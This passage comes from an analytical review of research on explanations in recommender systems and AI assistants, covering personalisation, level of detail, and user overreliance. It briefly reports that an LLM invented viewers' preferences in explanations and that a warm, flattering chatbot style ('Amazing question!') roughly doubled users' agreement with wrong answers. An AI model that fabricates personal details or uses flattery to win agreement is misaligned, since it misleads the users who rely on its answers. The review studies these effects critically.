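They suggest that personalised explanations produce stronger opinions, which can be further from the truth. For example, a viewer may expect to love a film because it stars her favourite actor, then find that he has only a small part. Another possible reason in the camera experiment is that the two versions gave different facts. Everyone in the non-personalised group learned the price, type and brand, but only 8% of the choices in the personalised group matched that combination. If price is a good guide to a camera's overall quality, some people lost a useful fact in exchange for one they had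 asked for. The experiment can't show whether this happened, but an assistant could make the same mistake by selecting what a user cares about most and leaving out what she most needs to know.

The use of reviews may also have made personalisation look worse than it is. The 22 cameras had 326 good reviews, 19 middling ones and 25 bad ones, so a participant's second rating partly reflected the reviewers' enthusiasm. An explanation that helps someone judge whether a camera suits her needs could be a poor guide to what reviewers think of it.

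Even so, the personalised camera explanations were poor guides to the second ratings. In that group, the second ratings averaged 4.95 with a standard deviation of 1.77. Someone who rated every camera 5 without reading anything would have had an average gap of at most about 1.77, which is smaller than the actual 1.88. The participants couldn't have known that 5 was a good guess, but an informative explanation should lead to a smaller gap than giving every camera the same rating. The correlation between first and second ratings, estimated from the published standard deviations, was roughly 0.36 with personalised explanations and 0.57 with non-personalised ones. With about 60 ratings per group, this difference could be due to chance.

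### Readier to judge cameras, but less accurate

The average gaps exclude people who answered "no opinion". In the camera experiment, 1.6% of first ratings were missing in the personalised group, against 16.7% in the non-personalised group and 23.9% in the baseline group. The personalised explanations made people feel able to judge nearly every camera, but their judgements were less accurate.

A personalised explanation could plausibly do harm this way. Someone who realises she can't judge a £600 camera will probably look for more information, while someone who has already formed an opinion may not. The study couldn't test this, because every participant had to read the reviews.

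The missing answers could also have distorted the comparison. If people in the non-personalised group declined to judge the most difficult cameras, their average gap would look smaller than it should. Tintarev and Masthoff considered filling in the missing gaps with 3 or 6 but rejected both, since either would misrepresent what people would have done. The two values are still useful as a check, because 3 is the largest possible gap for someone who picks the midpoint and 6 is the largest possible for anyone.

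| Cameras | Non-personalised | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap as published | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Each "no opinion" counted as 3 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| Each "no opinion" counted as 6 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The missing answers could explain the whole difference only if everyone who declined would have been wrong by the full length of the scale, for example by expecting to hate a camera and then loving it. That is very unlikely, so the personalised group was probably less accurate.

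For films, personalisation had no consistent effect on how readily people formed an opinion. In the first film experiment, 3.1% of people had no opinion after a personalised explanation, compared with 7.2% after a non-personalised one. In the second, the figures were 15.2% and 4.3%, a significant difference in the opposite direction. The main support for the idea that personal relevance creates unjustified confidence therefore comes from the camera results.

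### When people watched the films

In the fourth experiment, 48 people watched the films instead of reading about them. Tintarev and Masthoff used 15 short films lasting from 3 to 30 minutes, including *The Wrong Trousers* and *Mr. Bean's Christmas*. Each person watched up to three within an hour. The baseline explanation was a sentence on whether the film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 50 short films.

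| | Baseline | Non-personalised | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| No opinion before watching | 28.9% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Rating of the explanation | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

The baseline had the smallest gap, although people liked it least and it often left them with no opinion. Its gap was significantly smaller than that of the non-personalised explanations, but the difference from the personalised ones was borderline (p = 0.05).

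Part of this advantage may come from how the measure works, since it can favour ratings near the middle of the scale. If people's final opinions were spread evenly from 1 to 7, someone who always predicted 4 would be off by 1.71 on average, while someone who picked numbers at random would be off by 2.29, even though neither knew anything about the films. The baseline group's first ratings did cluster near the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 1.53 for the non-personalised group and 1.26 for the personalised group.

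The result again depends on how missing answers are counted. If each "no opinion" counts as a gap of 3, the baseline keeps a small lead, with 1.64 against 1.87 for non-personalised and 1.84 for personalised explanations. If each counts as 6, the baseline comes last. Tintarev and Masthoff also raise the possibility that a place in the top 50 is simply a good sign that people will enjoy a short film.

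Participants in this experiment also rated each film from its title alone, before reading anything else. They had no opinion 35.6% of the time at that point, but only 15.9% of the time after reading an explanation of any kind, so the baseline's success doesn't mean that people are better off with no explanation.

People did not prefer the personalised explanations this time. For most participants, these explanations named actors, but short films seldom have famous actors. For the animated films, the system listed the voice actors instead of characters such as Bugs Bunny or Gromit. One participant complained that "the director's name is even less recognizable than the actors' names". Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation makes people more satisfied only if the details mean something to them, so choosing the right kind of fact for a user is not enough.

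In the only experiment in which people experienced the items, personalised and non-personalised explanations led to almost equal gaps, which gives no sign that personalisation made expectations less accurate. Tintarev and Masthoff overstate the results when they conclude from all four experiments that personalisation was "in most cases clearly detrimental to effectiveness". Only one of the four differences was significant, and it came from people who had read reviews. A personalised explanation that names unknown actors is also hardly a fair test of personalisation.

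### Expecting too much and expecting too little

An average of absolute gaps counts disappointment and pleasant surprise as equally bad, but Tintarev and Masthoff reported in *Over- and underestimation in different product domains* (2008) that people considered a system less helpful when it led them to expect too much than when it led them to expect too little. People judged overestimation more harshly when the product was expensive. The paper classed cameras and holidays as expensive, and films and light bulbs as cheap.

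The published figures are enough to calculate average overestimation and average underestimation separately. The average absolute gap is their sum, and the average signed gap is overestimation minus underestimation. For personalised camera explanations, the absolute gap is 1.88 and the signed gap is −1.08, so overestimation averages (1.88 − 1.08) / 2 = 0.40 and underestimation averages (1.88 + 1.08) / 2 = 1.48.

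| Experiment | Overestimation, non-personalised | Overestimation, personalised | Underestimation, non-personalised | Underestimation, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| Films, second | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Cameras | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.48 |
| Films, watched | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

In the first three experiments, personalised explanations did worse on both overestimation and underestimation, so they were the worse choice however much weight we give to disappointment. In the fourth, they led to less overestimation but slightly more underestimation, so someone who mainly wants to avoid disappointment would prefer them. The groups were small, and most of these differences are probably within the range of chance.

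Of the extra 0.74 points of error with personalised camera explanations, 0.52 came from people expecting too little, so the explanations did not simply oversell the cameras. The glowing reviews must have contributed to underestimation in every group, but they don't explain why it was greater in the personalised group. Some people may have been disappointed by the zoom or resolution they had asked about and underrated a camera that reviewers loved.

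Overestimating a film or camera roughly corresponds to accepting a wrong answer from an AI assistant, and underestimating one to rejecting a correct answer. If the camera result carried over, personalised explanations would increase both errors. The usual worry about persuasive assistants is instead that users will accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

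Each group had only about 15 people, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The lack of a significant difference for films is therefore weak evidence that personalisation made no difference. The camera result was statistically significant in a test that accounted for repeated ratings by the same person and comparisons between several groups, but nobody seems to have replicated it.

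The explanations were also much cruder than what a current assistant would write. "It has an optical zoom of 11.0x" leaves the reader to work out whether that is good and what she could photograph with it. A language model could tell a birdwatcher that the zoom is long enough for birds at the far side of a pond. The templates never related a feature to the user's purpose in this way, and doing so might well make her expectations more accurate. But a language model could also make mistakes that a template filled from a product database rarely would. Tintarev and Masthoff called for tests with longer explanations and richer information about users.

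Choosing items at random was a good way to test explanations, but recommenders don't ordinarily work that way. They mostly show people things they will probably like, so an explanation that makes everything sound appealing would often be right. For this reason, Tintarev and Masthoff warn against moving explanations from one set of items to another.

### Later studies

A music experiment, *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), gives some further evidence that first impressions of an explained item poorly predict later opinions. People saw artists with explanations based on popularity or on what their friends liked, and rated how likely they were to listen. Some days later, they listened to the music and rated it. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.17. Explanations that gave the number of good friends who liked an artist led to the highest ratings at first, but ratings after listening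 did not differ significantly between the types of explanation.

No study so far seems to have repeated the full test with explanations written by a language model. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) reports part of such a test. The researchers recommended three films to each of 326 students and staff at a Belgian university, who rated the films and then, if they had been given explanations, rated those too. The film ratings did not differ significantly between people who got explanations and people who got none. This is mildly reassuring about overestimation, because explanations that raised people's hopes should also have raised these ratings. But the researchers didn't ask again after people had watched the films, and the same average rating can hide individual errors in both directions.

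The questionnaire results in that study also show why a second rating is needed. Some people read explanations based on films they had rated highly, while others read explanations based on how the recommender had calculated its prediction. The first group gave slightly higher ratings for transparency, although their explanations were less faithful because the recommender did not directly use the films mentioned.

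Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, found that people may not prefer true personal details to invented ones. They had a language model write explanations for film recommendations, sometimes with no information about the viewer's tastes, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. In a study with 216 people, these explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5 across six questions, compared with 3.57 for explanations written with the same instructions and a real viewing history. Explanations based only on the recommender's actual reasoning had the lowest average, 3.12, but they were also the shortest, at about 28 words.

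The participants judged recommendations made for other people, so they were less likely to notice an invented preference than if it had been attributed to them, as Wardatzky and colleagues also note. The researchers did not ask anyone to watch the films, so the study can't show whether the invented details would have led viewers to expect the wrong things.

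## How much detail and what style users of recommenders prefer

Feng and colleagues advised designers to balance personalisation against effort, assuming that personal details make an explanation more work to read. Other recommender studies give this assumption little support. Few of them measured effort, and people often preferred the more detailed text. When they didn't, something other than its length usually explained why better.

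### Three levels of detail in a tweet recommender

In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) compared three levels of detail in a system that recommended tweets to researchers and students. The system inferred each person's interests from their scientific publications, then looked for tweets on similar subjects. It could explain each tweet in three ways:

- **Basic:** the system highlighted the user's interest where it appeared in the tweet and gave a percentage for how well the tweet matched the user's interests.
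- **Intermediate:** a coloured grid showed how similar each of the user's interests was to each keyword in the tweet.
- **Advanced:** a diagram showed the steps of the algorithm, which turns interests and tweets into lists of numbers and compares them.

Users saw the basic explanation automatically and had to click for the others. Each level described the algorithm more accurately than the one before, and only the advanced level explained how it worked. The added detail was therefore about the system rather than the user.

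Chatti and colleagues analysed answers from 31 people, who rated every explanation on the seven aims that Tintarev and Masthoff listed. The participants also filled in questionnaires on six personal characteristics, including need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The study measured effort only through the efficiency rating, meaning whether the explanation helped people judge the recommendations faster. The researchers acknowledge that they could have used interaction times instead.

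Despite its title, the paper doesn't report which level of detail people preferred on average. The researchers used their statistical model only to test whether the effect of detail depended on personal characteristics.

### Which users wanted more

Four of the six characteristics made a significant difference to at least one rating.

| Users | Rating | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition | Satisfaction | Rose from basic to intermediate, but lowest for advanced |
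| Little experience with data graphics | Trust | Rose with each level |
| Much experience with data graphics | Trust | Highest for intermediate |
| Less open to new technology | Scrutability, effectiveness, efficiency | Lowest for advanced |
| High technical expertise | Efficiency | Higher than other users' ratings for basic and intermediate |

Surprisingly, people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, were least satisfied with the most detailed explanation. Their comments suggest this was because the diagram used example values instead of the user's own data, and some of the lettering was too small to read. One participant complained that it "does not differ from tweet to tweet". Of the 15 comments criticising this explanation, 12 came from people with a high need for cognition, who had presumably tried hardest to read it.

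The most detailed explanation was therefore also the least personal, so the ratings can't show whether people disliked the amount of detail or the lack of personalisation. Chatti and colleagues think the second is more likely, and accept that a personalised version of the diagram might have done better.

Some comments suggest that personal details save effort. Of the 13 people less open to new technology, 10 preferred the intermediate explanation because it used their actual interests. One said that this "leads to a quick validation of crossed interests". Mentioning an interest or film can also convey a lot of information in a few words to someone who knows it well.

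The statistical evidence for the patterns in the table is weak. Six characteristics and seven ratings make 42 combinations, of which about two should be significant by chance. The researchers found six, with p-values between 0.030 and 0.048, and none would survive a standard correction for 42 tests. Ratings on the different aims also tend to be correlated, so one chance result makes others more likely. These results don't justify giving some users longer explanations than others.

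People were clearer about wanting a choice. Of the 26 who commented on having several levels, 23 found it helpful to choose how much to see. Nine thought the advanced explanation might be too much, but the comment quoted for this group is about "a normal user", so they may have been guessing how other people would react. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) found, in a study with 170 participants, that people with a more interactive explanation also gave higher ratings for its quality, its effectiveness and their trust in the system.

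If users can open more detail when they want it, designers have less need to find one ideal length. But one participant in the tweet study expected to want detail "when something goes wrong". A researcher can easily see that a tweet is irrelevant to her work, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from an assistant may not notice the error, and so may never open the details.

### Praise with and without a warning

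Explanations of the same length can also differ in whether they mention any drawbacks. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people eight explanations for popular films. Four were one-sided, each with three attractive features, and four were two-sided, each with two attractive features and a mild drawback. The explanation for *Inglourious Basterds*, for example, listed its cast and its unusual view of the Second World War as attractions and its graphic violence as a drawback.

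People preferred the one-sided explanations on all four measures.

| Rating (1 to 5) | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Transparency | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Effectiveness | 3.44 | 3.18 |

The differences are small to medium, between 0.35 and 0.54 standard deviations. They are hard to attribute to honesty about drawbacks in general, because the two-sided texts also contained one fewer attractive feature, and the drawback always came last, after the word "however". One participant wrote, "Every time you see the explanations end with a negative, instantly I check out". A text that began with the violence and ended with the cast might have done better.

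The effectiveness result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use ratings to design explanations. When people rated whether a text gave enough information to assess the film, they gave lower ratings to the texts that included a warning, even though the warning could be the most useful part for someone who dislikes violence. People can evidently dislike reading bad news about a film and still want to know it. The participant who lost interest at the first negative also wanted explanations to name the genre, to avoid being surprised by a comedy that turned into a horror film.

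The transparency ratings are no more reliable. People read in the example texts that the features matched films they had watched before, although the researchers hadn't used anyone's viewing history. People still leaned towards agreeing that they understood why the system had recommended the film.

Ahmad and colleagues expect the preference for praise to be weaker where mistakes have more serious consequences. They cite earlier research in which people responded well to two-sided explanations of hotels, but also a study that found no significant difference for restaurants. Their own experiment doesn't show whether they are right, because it covered only films, most of which participants probably knew already.

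### When personal references help

Silva, Marinho and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems*, found a smaller benefit from personalisation than Feng and colleagues did. They asked 94 people for three films they liked and three they disliked. Each person then got two films that GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked for them, two random popular films and two films to avoid. The model explained half of these by referring to the person's stated tastes and the rest generically.

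For the four recommended films, the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in effectiveness or persuasiveness. People found the personalised text significantly more personal only when the film was random, not when the model had picked it. Silva and colleagues suggest that picking a film to suit the person had already made the explanation feel personal. If the model picks a tense thriller for someone who loves tense thrillers, a generic text that praises the tension will seem written for her.

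The effect of personalisation also depended on whether people knew the film. On a five-point scale, personalised explanations were about 0.28 points less convincing than generic ones for films people knew, but the estimates imply that they were about 0.22 points more convincing for films people didn't know. Ratings of effectiveness shifted in the same direction. Personal references seem to help most when people have little other information. Feng and colleagues collected ratings only for films people hadn't seen, so the two experiments agree better than their main results suggest.

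For the films to avoid, generic explanations were more effective and more persuasive. The researchers wonder whether this is because ChatGPT tends not to criticise films, in which case the result would come from the model rather than from viewers.

Silva and colleagues also modelled how the ratings were related. How convincing people found an explanation best predicted how well they thought it helped them judge the film. This fits the correlations Balog and Radlinski found between ratings.

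### Fuller explanations from language models

Studies that compared terse templates with the more elaborate explanations that language models write found that people preferred the elaborate ones, which is evidence against a general preference for shorter explanations. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024) summarises an experiment by Lubos and colleagues in which 97 people compared explanations by Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with conventional ones. They clearly preferred the model's explanations and liked their detail, creativity and background information. The explanations were harder to keep clear when the recommender's reasoning was more complex.

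*User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations* (Albert, Balfroid and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a pilot study with 25 AI researchers. The study started from a template that could justify a *Hunger Games* film by saying that it came from the same decade as *A Quiet Place*. Participants preferred an explanation that a language model wrote from a network of facts about the films, mainly because it was more detailed and pleasant to read. The model also added details that weren't in the network, and nobody had verified them.

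In these comparisons, the extra reading didn't outweigh the benefits of the language models' longer explanations. The models also wrote better prose than the templates, so the results don't show that people like length for its own sake.

The best evidence that an explanation can contain too much comes from the Belgian experiment by Manderlier and colleagues. They tested explanations based on the recommender's calculations, explanations based on films people had liked, and a version that combined the two. The combined version got significantly lower satisfaction ratings than either of the others, and people felt less able to make an informed decision with it, though the differences were small at most.

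Manderlier and colleagues suggest information overload as a possible reason, but they had told the language model to write at most two sentences in every version. People who read the combined version complained that some of the films it mentioned seemed unrelated to the recommendation. A shorter text with the same personal references would still have that problem.

Adding personal context can also raise ratings without adding length. In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026) had language models write two to four sentences about each recommendation, with or without information about the user. When the recommendations were just the most popular items, giving GPT-4.1-mini this information raised the average rating of its explanations from 2.53 to 4.05 out of 5 for music, and from 3.05 to 4.03 for films. The personal details made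 the popular items look as if they had been chosen to match the user's taste.

The judge in that experiment was also GPT-4.1-mini, so the scores may partly reflect a bias toward its own style. It gave almost identical scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction, which suggests it didn't judge them separately. A program also can't show how much personal detail a human reader would put up with.

### Effort in the few studies that measured it

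Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support and recommender systems*, found that explanations mostly made people less efficient. They reasonably attribute this to the extra information people had to process, but an explanation can take longer to use without being tiring. One study they reviewed found that long, confident explanations were more persuasive.

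*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) measured mental demand. Its 180 participants worked with a system that recommended a course of action and was sometimes wrong. Each participant got a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, facts about the situation that the system had used, both, or neither.

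The explanation and the facts increased mental demand equally and had a negligible effect on frustration. So even a single sentence can take noticeable effort to read, and people don't necessarily resent it. People who saw the facts also relied less on the system when they shouldn't have, and were better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. Similar amounts of effort can therefore be more or less useful, depending on what people are reading. The groups with only the facts or with neither came from earlier experiments, so differences between the participants may partly explain the results. The extra information was also about the task, not the user.

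| Study | What varied | Measure of effort | Result for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatti and colleagues | Detail about the system | Rating of whether it speeds up judgement | Depended on the user; no average reported |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Praise alone or with a drawback | None | – |
| Silva and colleagues | References to stated tastes | None | – |
| Lubos and colleagues | Language model or conventional text | None in Said's summary | – |
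| Albert and colleagues | Language model or template | Rating of efficiency | Best for the more detailed text |
| Manderlier and colleagues | Basis of the explanation | None | – |
| Srivastava and Feigh | Explanation and facts about the task | Ratings of mental demand and frustration | Demand rose; frustration barely changed |

Ratings of efficiency are a poor substitute for measuring effort. Albert and colleagues' participants gave their highest efficiency ratings to the explanation they liked best, although it was more detailed. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) compares the actual efficiency, effectiveness and persuasiveness of explanations with participants' perceptions of them, and reports a discrepancy. Its participants were most satisfied with explanations that compared the recommendation with things they had consumed before.

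The case for a trade-off between personalisation and effort is therefore weak. Such a trade-off would mean that personal details take effort to read, and that beyond some point this effort outweighs their appeal. If people instead preferred shorter text in general, they would dislike a long explanation whether or not it was personal. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare short and long explanations, each with and without personal details, and measure reading time and mental effort for all four. None of these studies did this. A general preference for shorter text looks even less likely than a trade-off, given how often people chose the more detailed explanation.

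Repetition may be a bigger problem than length. Manderlier and colleagues had only ten film ratings from each person, so their history-based explanations kept referring to the same few films, and participants complained. An assistant that mentions the user's marathon in every answer could become tiresome in the same way, even if each mention is short.

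## When people take the trouble to check an explanation

A short, pleasant explanation can still be hard to check, and a user who doesn't check it may accept a wrong answer. In many early experiments, people accepted an AI system's wrong answers at least as often with explanations as without them. Researchers had expected explanations to prevent this by showing people where the system had gone wrong.

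Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people often didn't check the explanations in those experiments because checking took about as much work as doing the task alone. If that is right, explanations should help when they make checking easy enough to be worth the effort. The researchers' own experiments mostly support this idea. This makes the film findings less likely to carry over to AI assistants, because a reference to someone's viewing history doesn't make a factual claim any easier to check.

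### Weighing the cost of a check

Someone who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, check it or work out the answer alone. On the cost-benefit account, people choose whichever option seems to offer the most for the effort, often without realising that they are choosing. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words, but a simple formula makes it easier to see what an explanation can change. It uses four quantities:

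- p is the chance, in the user's opinion, that the answer is right.
- L is what she loses if she acts on a wrong answer.
- d is the chance that a check would catch a mistake.
- c is the cost of the check in time and effort.

If she accepts the answer without checking it, she loses (1 − p)L on average. If she checks it, she loses (1 − p)(1 − d)L + c on average, assuming that a check never makes her reject a right answer. So checking is worthwhile when (1 − p)dL is greater than c.

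Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that her ticket is valid on an earlier train. If it isn't, she will have to pay £20 for a new ticket. She thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time and that a check would catch 90% of its mistakes. She values her time at £12 an hour. Finding and reading the ticket conditions would take her 30 minutes, but only five if the assistant links to the right paragraph.

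| | Accept | Check without a link | Check with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from wrong answers | £4.00 | £0.40 | £0.40 |
| Cost of her time | £0 | £6.00 | £1.00 |
| Total | £4.00 | £6.40 | £1.40 |

The link makes checking the answer worth her effort. Without it, she is better off accepting the answer, even if the explanation were clearer, because she would still have to find the conditions herself.

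Explanations should therefore matter most for hard tasks, where a good explanation can save people a lot of work in checking the answer. People can check the answers to easy tasks without help.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review similar models, in which people's reliance on an AI depends on how accurate they think it is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. Someone who overestimates the assistant can therefore weigh the costs sensibly and still check too little.

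### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 people online and asked them to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

In the first experiment, 340 people got either the AI's suggestion alone or the suggestion with the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake. In the second experiment, another 170 people got the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which is much harder to follow. In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on hard mazes, and each got a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other.

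The table shows how much higher the odds of accepting a wrong exit were in the first condition than in the second. The published figures appear to be log-odds, a standard scale for yes-or-no outcomes, so the table converts them to odds ratios.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
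| No explanation vs highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| 1-cent bonus vs 50-cent bonus | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The effect in hard mazes is large. An odds ratio of 5.7 means that someone who accepts 20% of wrong exits with the highlighted path would accept about 59% without it. In the fourth experiment, the highlighted path had an even larger effect in hard mazes. People also chose the right exit more often overall, so they weren't simply rejecting more suggestions.

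Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce overreliance in hard mazes and make no difference in easy ones. The evidence for the claim about easy mazes is weak. The interval for the effect in easy mazes is so wide that it includes the effect found in hard mazes, and they don't report a direct test of whether the two effects differ. People also accepted far fewer wrong exits in easy mazes to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

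The result for written paths is more convincing and more relevant to assistants. The text described the same route as the highlighting, but people who read it did no better than people with no explanation. An explanation can contain everything needed to find a mistake and still not help if it takes too much work to use.

The third experiment made mistakes even easier to see. In one version, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. This result comes from only about 45 decisions, but it suggests that people reject bad advice when the mistake is obvious.

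The bonus also had the expected effect. At the base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a second of work was worth a third of a cent. If the AI was wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check would earn an average of 0.2 cents with the small bonus, or less than a second's pay, and 10 cents with the large one, or 30 seconds' pay. But money can't be the only benefit people considered, because the highlighted path also helped in the first experiment, which had no bonus. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

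In the fifth experiment, 76 people could give up part of their payment to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one, a difference worth roughly 2 cents. They gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones. This supports the claim that explanations are worth more when the task is harder, though each credit was worth twice as much money in the medium mazes.

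### From mazes to factual answers

A maze suits explanations unusually well because a reader can confirm the exit without outside knowledge, by checking that the path never crosses a wall. A paragraph about Brazil's population can be coherent and still contain a wrong figure, which the reader can find only by looking elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used "perfect" explanations and left open what would happen with worse ones.

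They had first tried to test their idea with questions about Wikipedia passages, which are closer to what people ask assistants. The passages were one or five paragraphs long, and the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. The effects did not look large, so the researchers stopped early and switched to mazes. They think even the longer passages were too easy, since many people said they had skimmed or searched for key words. That may be true, but the main evidence for the account still comes from a task chosen after a more realistic one had shown little effect.

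### Making people think before they see the advice

Another way to get people to check is to change when they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this before the maze experiments, and its results helped prompt the cost-benefit account. The study borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression.

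The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had found and suggested four substitutes, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour similarity. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the mistake by comparing its list with the photo.

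In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. There were three forcing designs:

- People had to click to see the suggestion.
- People made their own choice first and could then change it.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the researchers combined them.

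| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people succeeded more than three times as often with designs that forced them to think as with ordinary designs, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, success fell from about 72% with the ordinary designs to about 67% with the forcing designs, which nearly cancelled the benefit. Success over all the questions did not improve significantly.

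Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If those rates stayed the same, the forcing designs would lead to fewer right choices than the ordinary ones once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. This is a rough estimate from small differences, but it shows why an assistant that is usually right shouldn't make people stop and think before every answer. Doing so could still be sensible where a mistake would be serious.

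The forcing designs were less demanding and less disliked than the paper's abstract suggests. People rated them as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly and not significantly lower, and mental demand was practically the same. The abstract's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs comes mainly from correlations showing that people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

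The dislike came from people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. They trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while other people rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues also say that people with a high need for cognition benefited more, but that is less clear. When the AI was wrong, this group's success in finding the right ingredient rose by 21 points, compared with 17 for everyone else. Only this group improved significantly at choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute, and its success rate was still just 11%, up from 2%.

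In terms of the formula, someone who has already chosen an ingredient has done most of the checking. If the AI suggests a different one, she only needs to ask which of them is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this slightly differently, suggesting that with forcing, simply accepting the advice takes more effort.

### Checking in ordinary conversations

People in experiments know that someone is watching how they use the AI. In the saved conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, users questioned or disputed more than a quarter of the answers that could be checked, but the rate varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such answers, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of them. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

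The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of what the user would do next. Users asked only slightly more questions when an answer expressed uncertainty. They asked and objected noticeably more when it included a web address, which fits the idea that links make checking easier, but people may also be more likely to get links on subjects where they already have doubts. Even the topic of the conversation and its stage predicted the user's reaction only a little better than chance.

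Many of these users were asking the assistant itself for confirmation. Typing "Are you sure?" takes almost no effort, but it may not catch many mistakes if the same system replies. The records don't show whether the users' doubts were justified.

### Who looks elsewhere

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which web pages people opened while using a chatbot. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a web search or use any other source. They earned 10 pence for each correct answer.

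Most people either always looked elsewhere or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 didn't open any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look, and people were more likely to look when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how likely they were to look.

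This pattern can fit the cost-benefit account, although people who weigh effort against reward would be expected to check some answers and not others. The reward and the search button were the same for every question, and people couldn't know which answers were wrong before checking. The biggest difference was in how much people trusted chatbots, which would lead some to check every time and others never to check. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so what people found when they checked may have affected it.

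The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict whether they answered correctly, while opening other AI tools was associated with slightly higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict or mislead, so many people probably put effort into a check that had little chance of catching the mistake. A web search might work better on easier questions.

The chatbot also answered in either a neutral or a warm style, with the same information in both. The warm style added "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. It did not significantly change how often people looked elsewhere, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.03).

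Yazan and colleagues emphasise this effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057), so warmth may have made people agree more whether the chatbot was right or wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers people gave, perhaps because some people who followed the warm chatbot would otherwise have chosen a different wrong option.

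### What overreliance looks like

Browser history shows which pages someone opened, but not how carefully they read them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, captured more detail by recording people's clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and measured how many ended up in the participants' final work.

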